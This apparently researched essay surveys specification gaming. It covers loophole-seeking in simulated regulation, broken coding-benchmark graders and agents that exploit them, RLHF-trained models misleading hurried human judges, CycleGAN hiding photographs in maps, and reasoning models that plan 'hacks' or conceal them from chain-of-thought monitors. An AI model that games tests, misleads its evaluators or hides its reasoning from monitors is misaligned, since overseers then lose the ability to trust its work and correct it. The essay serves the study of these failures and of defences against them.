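Ordinary updates reduced harm by about 4 percent and had almost no effect on how many firms stayed close to the limit. Adding checks on actual harm and random variation in audits reduced harm by about 12 percent compared with the unchanged precise rule, without increasing the average number of audits. Most of this benefit came from the checks on harm, which still detect harm when a firm rewords its conduct to fit a rule. Removing these checks raised harm to 0.197, while removing the random variation raised it only to 0.179.

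Even with these checks, about 80 percent of firms used some strategy near the edge of the law. The figures depend on costs and harms chosen for the simulation, not on data from real firms, and the checks work only when a regulator can observe the harm. Under those assumptions, repairs aimed at outcomes reduced the harm but did not stop firms from looking for loopholes.

### Testing a rule before it takes effect

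Testing draft regulations with RL can be useful whether or not the cycle of loopholes and repairs ever settles, because a regulator who learns of a profitable loophole before a law takes effect can fix it before anyone has built a business on it. *LegalSim* (2025), which simulates agents exploiting court procedure, recommends a similar trial for legal procedures written as computer code. It also proposes randomizing schedules and making long chains of burdensome filings more expensive.

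Searching for exploits may uncover more flaws than reading a draft. Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers plant serious flaws in existing legislation, for example by narrowing a definition so that some prohibited conduct became legal. They asked six language models to review the altered text as if it had not yet taken effect. The best model identified the planted flaw 10 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. The models dated from spring 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

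The comparison with SocioHack's 61 percent is also uneven. Sadler and Sherburn accepted only one correct answer per law, whereas a model in SocioHack had 60 attempts at about ten amendments and a score to guide it. Many of the planted legal flaws were drafting errors that created no obvious profit. An optimizer looking for points could miss such an error, just as it would miss a false fail.

Building the simulator is a larger difficulty. Liu and colleagues started from documented loopholes, so they knew which kinds of conduct had been profitable when they listed the actions and their consequences. People drafting a new law don't have that knowledge. If a profitable action is missing from the list, a plan that relies on it gets no reward for doing so, and training doesn't favor it. Airbus's analysts had the same problem with their list of equipment failures.

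Liu and colleagues advise regulators to treat the output as hypotheses for legal experts to check. That could take considerable work, because a draft regulation has no later amendments yet to help experts separate good ideas from bad. On a scale from 1 to 4, Gemini-3-flash rated the feasibility of RL's exploits at 2.8 for real regulations and only 1.9 in the invented worlds.

Sadler and Sherburn suggested having lawyers write an entirely new bill with planted flaws, so that a model with internet access could not compare it with an existing law. The same bill could test the method proposed for regulators. One team would plant the flaws, and a second team that did not know where they were would build the simulator and train a model in it. The share of planted flaws the model found would show how much SocioHack's success depended on its builders knowing the loopholes in advance.

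## Coding benchmarks whose tests rejected correct solutions

In SocioHack, the model could only discover flaws that earned it points. Some grading errors instead deny a system points it deserves. The best-documented examples come from coding benchmarks, which are sets of automatically tested programming tasks that developers use to compare AI models.

### A grader with one error of each kind

Suppose a model is learning to write a program that sorts numbers, and the grader runs each program on one fixed list. The task doesn't say how to separate the numbers in the output, but the grader accepts only spaces, so it rejects correct programs that print commas (a false fail). It also accepts a program that ignores its input and prints a stored copy of the right answer (a false pass).

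At first, 49 percent of the model's attempts are honest programs that print spaces, 50 percent are honest programs that print commas, and 1 percent print the stored answer. Honest programs sort correctly 40 percent of the time, while the stored answer always passes. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each round of training discards failed attempts and that the next round has the same mix as the attempts that passed.

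| Rounds of training | Honest, spaces | Honest, commas | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| 8 | 3% | 0% | 97% |

A developer who reads 100 attempts before training will see one stored answer and about 20 correct programs that the grader rejected. After eight rounds, almost every attempt is a stored answer, and no programs with commas remain, so the developer can no longer see that the grader rejects them. Real training changes a model more gradually, but in the same direction. The best time to look for false fails is therefore before or early in training, while false passes are easiest to find later.

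The stored answer came to dominate because it passed more often than genuine attempts at sorting. If those attempts always sorted correctly, the stored answer would level off at 2 percent. An optimizer favors a false pass only if it earns more reward than the genuine solutions the model can already produce.

### What each kind of error does to training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added deliberate errors to a perfect grader. They also kept the original grader so they could compare the reward with the models' real accuracy.

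In one test, the grader rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting symbol. The models stopped using the symbol and eventually became about as accurate as models trained with the perfect grader. Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers that were only close to correct, almost every attempt earned reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake code with a made-up result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict how badly training would go.

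The false fails did little harm partly because nobody needed the formatting symbol. In another test, the grader rejected correct answers written in English. Egashira and colleagues measured only whether the arithmetic was right, so a model that stopped answering in English would still appear to have recovered. If a grader wrongly rejects something users need, a model can stop producing it while its reward keeps rising.

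The asymmetry also depends on the errors following a pattern, because a model can't learn to trigger errors that occur at random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs with random grading errors. The best average test score was 0.896 when the grader failed half of the correct work and passed 5 percent of the wrong work, and 0.878 when the two rates were swapped. Most settings were run only once, so this small difference means little.

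### Eighteen months of false fails in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, published in 2023, gives a model the description of a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the code to fix it. The project's programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, and the model doesn't see them, so a correct solution that differs from theirs can fail.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers examined 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people labelling each one. They flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, the solution had to issue a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI removed every task that even one of the three reviewers considered seriously flawed, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.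 GPT-4o's score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new one, perhaps partly because the new one contained a larger share of easy tasks.

Many false fails survived this screening. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six of them reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or 82 tasks:

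- In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that fixed the fault without creating a function of that name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for additional functions. The programmers of one project had fixed three faults at once, and the task described one of them but tested all three.
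- The other 7 tasks had various problems.

OpenAI summarized the result as tests that reject correct solutions, but in its detailed account it also faulted some of the problem descriptions. The distinction hardly matters for most of these tasks, because a model fails in the same way whether the test is too strict or the description leaves too much out.

The failures had been visible since August 2024, but they looked like models failing hard tasks. Running the original fix would not have revealed the flaw, because the tests were written for that fix and it passes them. To expose a test that rejects correct solutions, someone needs a correct solution that works differently from the original fix, and has to recognize that it is correct.

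### Failures that showed the auditors where to look

The models helped to find these flaws, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks from those that o3 kept getting wrong. If the benchmark had no flawed tasks beyond the 82 that the auditors found, a random sample of 138 tasks would have included about 23 of them.

A stronger model also gives a clearer signal, because as a model gets better at sound tasks, the broken ones form a larger share of what it still fails. GPT-4o had failed about 334 of the 500 tasks, so the 82 broken tasks could have made up at most about a quarter of its failures. They made up well over half of the tasks that o3 had trouble with.

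This signal is useful only if developers record failures and read the records. A task that every attempt fails is useless to many training methods, so developers have a reason to drop it. If they drop it without checking why the attempts failed, they also discard any evidence that its tests rejected a correct solution. The Avalon-M1 team checked, and corrected or dropped the broken tasks.

A model's memory can also hide tests that reject correct solutions, because people have less reason to suspect the tests once a model has passed them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's chain of thought mentioned the software version that introduced it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact wording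 from some tasks.

A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, and some of that may have come from flawed tasks that a model passed from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The replacement had the same flaw

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. From these counts, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent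 of the public tasks were broken.

Another auditor, quoted in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable, reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

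Some of the broken tasks instead had tests that an incomplete solution could pass. The AI agents identified this as the main problem in 4.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4 percent.

Models probably passed other broken tasks as well, judging by their scores. A model that scored 80.3 percent passed 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of those it passed were broken by their count, and at least 105 by the engineers' count. Incomplete tests could explain about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. In the remaining cases, presumably either the model guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or the reviewers mistook a difficult task for a broken one.

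### Full marks without solving a task

False passes are much easier to find deliberately. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit eight well-known benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent scored 100 percent, or very nearly, on six of them without solving any tasks. It scored about 98 percent on the seventh and 73 percent on the eighth.

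*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits ten benchmarks with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for flaws and build a working exploit. It reports 219 flaws, and exploits that earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In many cases a single flaw affected every task in a benchmark, such as when the grader relied on results that the agent could alter. By contrast, OpenAI's engineers had to examine tasks one at a time to establish where tests had rejected correct solutions.

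Exploits are also easier to prove than false fails. An agent that has done no work should score zero, so a high score is enough to show that the grader is wrong. To prove a false fail, someone must show that the rejected solution is correct, which is the judgment the tests were supposed to automate. The two errors are easy to confuse. Wang, Li and colleagues say OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but it mainly found tests that rejected correct ones.

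Patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it searched again. Patching cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks. Three rounds of patching brought the share below 10 percent in all four, and to zero in two of them. The other patched benchmarks had flaws in their basic design, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. The patches could also have introduced new false fails, which BenchJack did not check for.

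BenchJack was told to look for exploits, whereas the models in Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) were asked to solve 20 programming tasks from three large open-source projects. To keep them from finding the answer, Gui removed the later history that might contain the fix and blocked internet access. Nearly every model tried to find it anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, and more often on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, with essentially no such attempts. Gui tested no GPT models.

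These were attempts to find an existing solution, not false passes, and the count may include some innocent behaviour. Gui's most serious category covers listing the software installed on the machine, which he accepts was ordinary engineering in one task. He believes models learned to search for fixes while training in environments that leaked them. This is plausible, since the small model in *Arctic-SWE* learned to do so within 200 steps. However, Gui did not train any models to test it.

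False fails could strengthen this habit. If the tests require a function name that the task never mentions, a model that solves the task itself will usually earn nothing, while one that copies the original fix earns full reward. Training on such tasks would teach a model to look for the original fix. None of these studies tested this directly.

### Do stronger models expose more flaws?

The audits suggest that stronger models make flaws easier to find, but a result from *SpecBench* seems to point the other way. Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to build a complete piece of software, such as a database. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. The benchmark measures the gap

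Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but it could not group rows by a column that came from a join.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Weaker models, as ranked by the general-knowledge exam MMLU, passed fewer held-out tests and so had larger gaps between the two pass rates. If exploits alone caused these gaps, weaker models would be finding more flaws in the tests than stronger ones.

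However, the gap also includes ordinary lack of skill. *SpecBench* found few deliberate exploits in the programs and many features that did not work together, which can happen simply because a model isn't good enough to write a better program. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points for a database, but increased it by 25 points for a C compiler and hardly changed it for several other tasks. If the gap came only from models aiming at incomplete tests, better tests should have reduced it more consistently. A small gap also doesn't prove that a program is good, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

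The result is a good reason for caution when a weaker model's code passes the tests. It doesn't show that weaker models are better at finding flaws, or that stronger ones have stopped exploiting them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced one of the most blatant exploits, a "compiler" that looked up stored answers and passed 97 percent of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones, but the search program around the agent chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

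More searching can make exploits more common even when the model stays the same. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the SpecBench team, agents tried to speed up GPU programs. The gap between success on the visible measure and in realistic use grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Greater skill has a less predictable effect, because a model that can do the task properly may gain nothing from an exploit, just as the stored answer has no advantage over a real sorting program that is always correct. Rajan's stronger attacker found more hackable tasks than the weaker one, but he had asked both to write false fixes.

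People may also give stronger models longer tasks, where the gaps tend to be larger. In *SpecBench*, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

*SpecBench* also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs, and it passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Most of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted without reporting an error, such as one that defined the same variable twice. The suite used during development checked only that valid programs worked, so rejecting invalid ones would not have raised the compiler's score.

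## Exploits that human judges did not recognize

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but for many tasks only a person can tell whether the work is good. Developers therefore often train systems on people's judgments, with either a person or a model trained to imitate people's ratings as the grader. An exploit is then wrong or unwanted work that looks right to the grader. Some exploits give viewers no sign of a problem, unlike the one in the boat race, where anyone watching could see that something had gone wrong.

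### A claw in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers trained a robot to grasp objects without writing a reward for grasping. The agent started by acting at random. Every so often, a person watched two video clips of its behaviour and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The training program inferred a reward from these choices, and the agent learned to maximize it. People's choices sometimes guided the agent better than a conventional written reward did.

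In the grasping task, the agent learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, which made it look on screen as if the claw was holding the object. Dharna and colleagues explain that the judges saw the scene from only one angle, so they had little information about the distance between the two. In Jackson's terms, E included the assumption that a claw that seems to grasp an object on screen is grasping it.

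OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. The fix did not require a new training method, but it may have left other ways to fool the judges, such as touching the object without gripping it. Asking the robot to lift the object and carry it somewhere would have tested more directly whether it had grasped the object.

### Photographs hidden in maps

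The image program that hid aerial photographs in maps, mentioned earlier, was called CycleGAN. It had to satisfy two graders. One, a second neural network, judged whether each map looked like a real map. The other compared the original photograph with the version that CycleGAN restored from the map:

error = average difference between the photograph and the restored photograph

The developers wanted the program to learn what buildings and roads look like in both kinds of picture. But an ordinary map leaves out details such as the dots on a roof, and the program could reduce its error further by hiding them in the maps it made.

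In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu and colleagues found that the hidden signal consisted of tiny variations between neighbouring pixels. An image has ample room for such a signal. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Making each number odd or even to encode one bit would hide about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions, without changing any number by more than 1. CycleGAN learned its own code, but it had the same spare capacity available.

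A person who inspected the maps would have passed them too. The hidden signal came to light because the restored photograph was suspiciously good, which a developer can recognize only by knowing how good it could be without such a signal. Another test would be to round the map's colours slightly and restore the photograph again. If the program really recognized buildings, the result would hardly change, but rounding would probably destroy a hidden signal. According to Dharna and colleagues, Chu's team showed that the signal also made CycleGAN especially vulnerable to attackers who tamper with such faint patterns.

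### Judges with three minutes or ten

Language models can also mislead people by arguing well for a wrong answer. Developers train many models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then trains to earn high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. It was an early experiment with small models of about 7 billion parameters, and other researchers have since disputed part of it.

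The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answer. In the programming task, the model had to solve a problem in Python, and its program counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem. There were 34 tests per problem on average.

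For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about these passages and the other on the general preferences of users on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they imitated the judges by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They based this rule on a pilot study in which judges had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule agreed with the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

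Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
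|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so the extra approval was almost entirely undeserved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its results can't be explained by the trained model failing on different questions.

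The table also shows which kind of grading error increased. An extra false pass adds to both approval and errors, while an extra false fail adds to errors and subtracts from approval. If correctness stayed the same, then

extra false passes = (rise in errors + rise in approval) / 2

extra false fails = (rise in errors − rise in approval) / 2

For programming, this gives about 14 more false passes per 100 answers and no increase in false fails. For reading, the task-specific reward gives 11 more false passes and 5 more false fails, while the general reward gives 8 more false passes and 1 fewer false fail. The increase was mostly in false passes, as one would expect when an optimizer searches for answers that a judge scores too highly.

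The judges put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training, an average of 558 seconds, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Yet most judges got worse at evaluating the answers, including 90 percent of the programming judges. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often.

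### How the wrong answers passed

Even before RLHF, the reading model invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or unrelated to its answer. Some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. Invented statistics persuaded one judge. Other arguments quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so a judge who checked the quotation would have found it there.

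The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of a judge's three to five tests, which the model had never seen. In one comparison, its program passed 26.8 percent of the full test set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent. The judge's tests ranked the trained model's program higher because it passed all of them, while the untrained model's program failed the first.

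The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that do one job each) and more tangled control flow. Wen and colleagues think this made judges rely on tests, which the model was good at passing, instead of following the logic. The model also made fewer of the errors that judges usually looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

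Wen and colleagues warned that developers may not catch such exploits by checking a few examples, because developers are human and can miss what the judges missed. Developers would then lose the safeguard that worked for CoastRunners and SMAC, where researchers found the exploit as soon as they watched the agent play.

### A story the model could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the experiment may explain much of the result. When they reran the reading experiment with the original code, they reproduced the reported rise in reward without a rise in accuracy. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

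Chandna and colleagues traced this to the training setup. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before giving them to the model. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it judged that 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to settle the question. A model that answered correctly whenever the passage was sufficient and guessed otherwise would have been right only about 57 percent of the time. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

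The critics then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they no longer saw reward hacking. They also tested the other changes alone, shortening the passages again and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The full passage therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the new model or the new prompts may have been enough to stop the hacking.

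This replication covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. The repaired model still got 28 percent of its answers wrong, and nobody tested whether people would find those answers more convincing than before. The critics did not rerun the programming experiment either, but they found that its code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read. They wrote in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

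In the forum version, the original researchers reply that they deliberately limited the reward model's information because real judges in a hurry can't check a long text either, and that many developers shorten their inputs. They had not told the model to deceive anyone. Their reply is a fair defence of the claim that nobody planned the deception, but it gives less support to the claim that ordinary RLHF produces it, because the original paper presented its training as standard practice and, according to Chandna and colleagues, did not mention that the reward model was missing text. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive for models to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

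The reading result now supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Training made wrong answers more convincing to people in a hurry when neither the model nor its grader had the facts. We can infer little from the size of this effect about what happens when developers supply the facts. Nobody has tried to replicate the programming result, which is part of the reason it has held up better.

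The missing text was a latent flaw in a training environment, and the optimizer exposed it. The model answered B almost every time, a pattern that is obvious to someone who counts the answers but not to someone who reads a single argument for B.

### Why repeated repair may not be enough

Engineers usually build a system, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Two essays by AI safety researchers explain why this approach might fail for systems that learn from human judgment.

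In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who was also first author on the claw experiment paper, distinguished goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote requires understanding what Bob wants and what Alice would do, and no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it greatly increases the number of strategies they can test against a measure.

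He thought that people would manage "for a while" by recognizing bad results, improving the measures and adding restrictions. But as systems grew more complicated, these repairs would become too hard for people to work out. People would then hand the work to automated search, which needs a measure of its own and so has the same weakness. He also worried that successfully fixing small failures could remove the warnings that would prompt a larger response.

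John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) applied a similar argument to RLHF. He imagined a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. Some developers fix the errors, but it is also profitable to stop the program from reporting them. Customers then still have the problems, but the executive can no longer see them. Wentworth thought RLHF had the same effect, because a judge's feedback removes the faults the judge sees and favours those the judge overlooks. Selection alone is enough to cause this, even if the model isn't clever.

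Wentworth also considered flaws that people would not recognize even with a warning. In his example, a medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder. One adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little to decide between them, and listening to them argue may not help. He could run the experiment, but that would mean mixing explosives from instructions he doesn't understand. Other flaws take too long to appear. Leaded petrol worked well in engines, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades to reveal how it harmed people.

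### A hundred flaws repaired in rounds

The effect of repairing only what people notice can be worked out for an invented example. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. People notice and repair each of 80 conspicuous flaws with a 90 percent chance per round, and each of 20 subtle flaws with a 10 percent chance. After n rounds, the expected number left is

80 × 0.1ⁿ + 20 × 0.9ⁿ

| Round | Reports of conspicuous flaws | Reports of subtle flaws | All reports | Flaws left afterwards |
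|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 2 | 74 | 26 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 9 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 13.1 |

About 15 flaws remain when the fourth round begins, nearly all of them subtle, even though that round produces 98 percent fewer reports than the first. Reducing the number of subtle flaws below one would take 29 rounds.

The early reports would mislead a developer who assumed that all flaws were equally easy to notice. Seeing reports fall from 74 to 9, the developer would infer that people catch about 88 percent of the flaws in each round and that the system began with about 84. After repairing 83, the developer would expect one to be left, but there are 17. Reports fall less steeply in later rounds, which is a clue, but with one or two reports per round, nobody could distinguish this from chance.

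The answer depends mostly on the assumptions about subtle flaws:

| Changed assumption | Flaws left after three rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 14.7 |
| People catch 99 percent of conspicuous flaws per round | 14.6 |
| People catch 50 percent of subtle flaws per round | 2.6 |
| People never catch subtle flaws | 20.1 |
| One in ten repairs of a conspicuous flaw only makes it subtle | 21.2 |

The last row corresponds to Wentworth's argument about RLHF. If training against a judge turns even a tenth of the noticed flaws into subtle ones that the judge misses, the system ends up with more subtle flaws than it started with, even though its total number of flaws falls by almost four fifths.

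The example also assumes that flaws stay equally easy to notice between rounds, that repairs create no new flaws, and that people notice each flaw independently. It treats all flaws as equally harmful, but leaving 15 subtle flaws may be acceptable if they are mostly trivial. Nobody has measured the 80, the 20 or the two percentages for a real system, so the example illustrates an argument and does not estimate any actual risk.

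### Better tools, complete checks and deeper repairs

One remedy is to help the judges. Adding white lines was a simple way to do this in the grasping task. In the invented example, raising the catch rate for subtle flaws from 10 to 50 percent leaves fewer than three of them. For language models, researchers have proposed having other models break a task into parts, write test cases, criticize an answer or debate it in front of the judge. A tool that compares quotations with the passage would have exposed those that Wen's model made up, but not the real ones it took out of context. Wen and colleagues noted that most studies of such aids, with one exception they named, had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

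A tool that detects deliberately planted flaws can still miss exploits that nobody planted. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, the probe separated good and bad outputs almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 percent where guessing would score 50. On Wen's own model, where nobody had planted the behaviour, it did little better than guessing.

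This matters for how researchers test their tools, because planted exploits are the easiest to count. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it does so, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Four teams had investigated a similar model in an earlier exercise, and the researchers found it useful for comparing auditing methods. Such a model shows whether a method can find the planted exploit, but Wen's probe is a reason not to assume that the method will find others.

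Complete checks avoid the limits of a human judge. A proof-checking program doesn't get tired or run out of time, and it isn't affected by a persuasive style. Wen's results support this, since the models trained on true correctness improved at the task and misled people less. But a complete check covers only what someone has managed to write down, so it is also a specification and can be wrong in the same ways as any other. Christiano's hard-to-measure goals are those for which nobody knows how to write a complete check.

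The third reply is to repair causes instead of symptoms, as the Avalon-M1 team recommended for its environments. In the invented example, suppose the 20 subtle flaws come from four causes, five flaws each, and that noticing any one flaw leads developers to remove its cause, which also removes the other four. People then have a 41 percent chance per round of finding each cause, and about four flaws remain after three rounds instead of 15. Full passages had a similar effect in the reading experiment. When Chandna and colleagues supplied them, the model had a way to find the right answer and the grader had a way to recognize it, and accuracy rose without a rule against invented statistics or misleading quotations.

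Wentworth's argument and these replies are both consistent with iteration working on some tasks and failing on others. Tasks differ in how quickly and clearly they reveal mistakes, and researchers can sometimes restate a problem so that it reveals more of them. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that accepts it everywhere. Its author thought trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

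### Too little time, or no possible judge

Wen's judges had only three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. People without a time limit had already found the right answers, so the passage contained the information the judges needed. But those people never saw the model's arguments, so their success doesn't prove that the judges would have resisted those arguments if given an hour. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare judges of different ability, although either test would have shown how quickly extra effort improves judges' accuracy.

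The claw and CycleGAN exploited gaps in what people could see, and studying the same pictures for longer would probably have helped little. A depth cue or a numerical test supplied the missing information. In all three cases, a judge with more resources could establish the truth, and developers can decide whether those resources are worth providing.

The medieval lord's position is different, because more time examining the powder would not help him and he can't tell which expert to trust. None of these experiments covers an exploit that no available judge could recognize, and no experiment of this design could, because researchers must know which answers were wrong to count the wrong ones that judges accepted. They can only compare a weak judge with a stronger one and measure how the gap changes as the task gets harder. If tools that help hurried readers also help people judge work beyond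 their own expertise, that would be some evidence against Wentworth's pessimism, but applying it to tasks where nobody knows the right answers would still be an extrapolation.

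## Reward hacking in the training of reasoning models

Wen's judges saw only the model's finished answer. Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. They also do this during training, so a developer may be able to find signs of an exploit there that would be hard to spot in the finished work.

### Exploits that models planned in writing

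In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published a study that looked for reward hacking in the reasoning of a model that OpenAI was training on coding tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces several passages of this reasoning. In one, the model considers changing a checking function to "always return true". In another, it notices that the tests only call the main program and look at what it returns, so it decides to report success for an empty input without doing any work, and ends with "Let's hack".

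A reviewer who saw only the second program would see a special case for empty input, which careful programmers also write. The real reason for it appears in the chain of thought. Developers can't read every rollout, so they often have another language model, called a monitor, read the reasoning and flag suspicious passages.

A monitor of this kind depends on what the model writes down. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that affected the evaluation. Rogero reports that 72 percent of the hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. In the other 28 percent, a monitor would have had to rely on the model's actions. Even a written rationale may not look suspicious. Thaman took the result to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate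 problem-solving.

An agent's actions alone can reveal a good deal about whether it is reward hacking. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a programming environment in which agents could easily hard-code the answers to test cases or edit the test files. To detect this, they compared held-out tests, a language model judge and a check for edited files, and had people review the results. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little. Ambiguous cases are harder to score because people may also disagree about whether the agent cheated.

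Rogero reports that Baker and colleagues also found that a model penalized for its visible reasoning can keep using an exploit while no longer revealing it in that reasoning. Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, but they don't always succeed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, discloses that a fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally used the chain of thought in the reward. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations.

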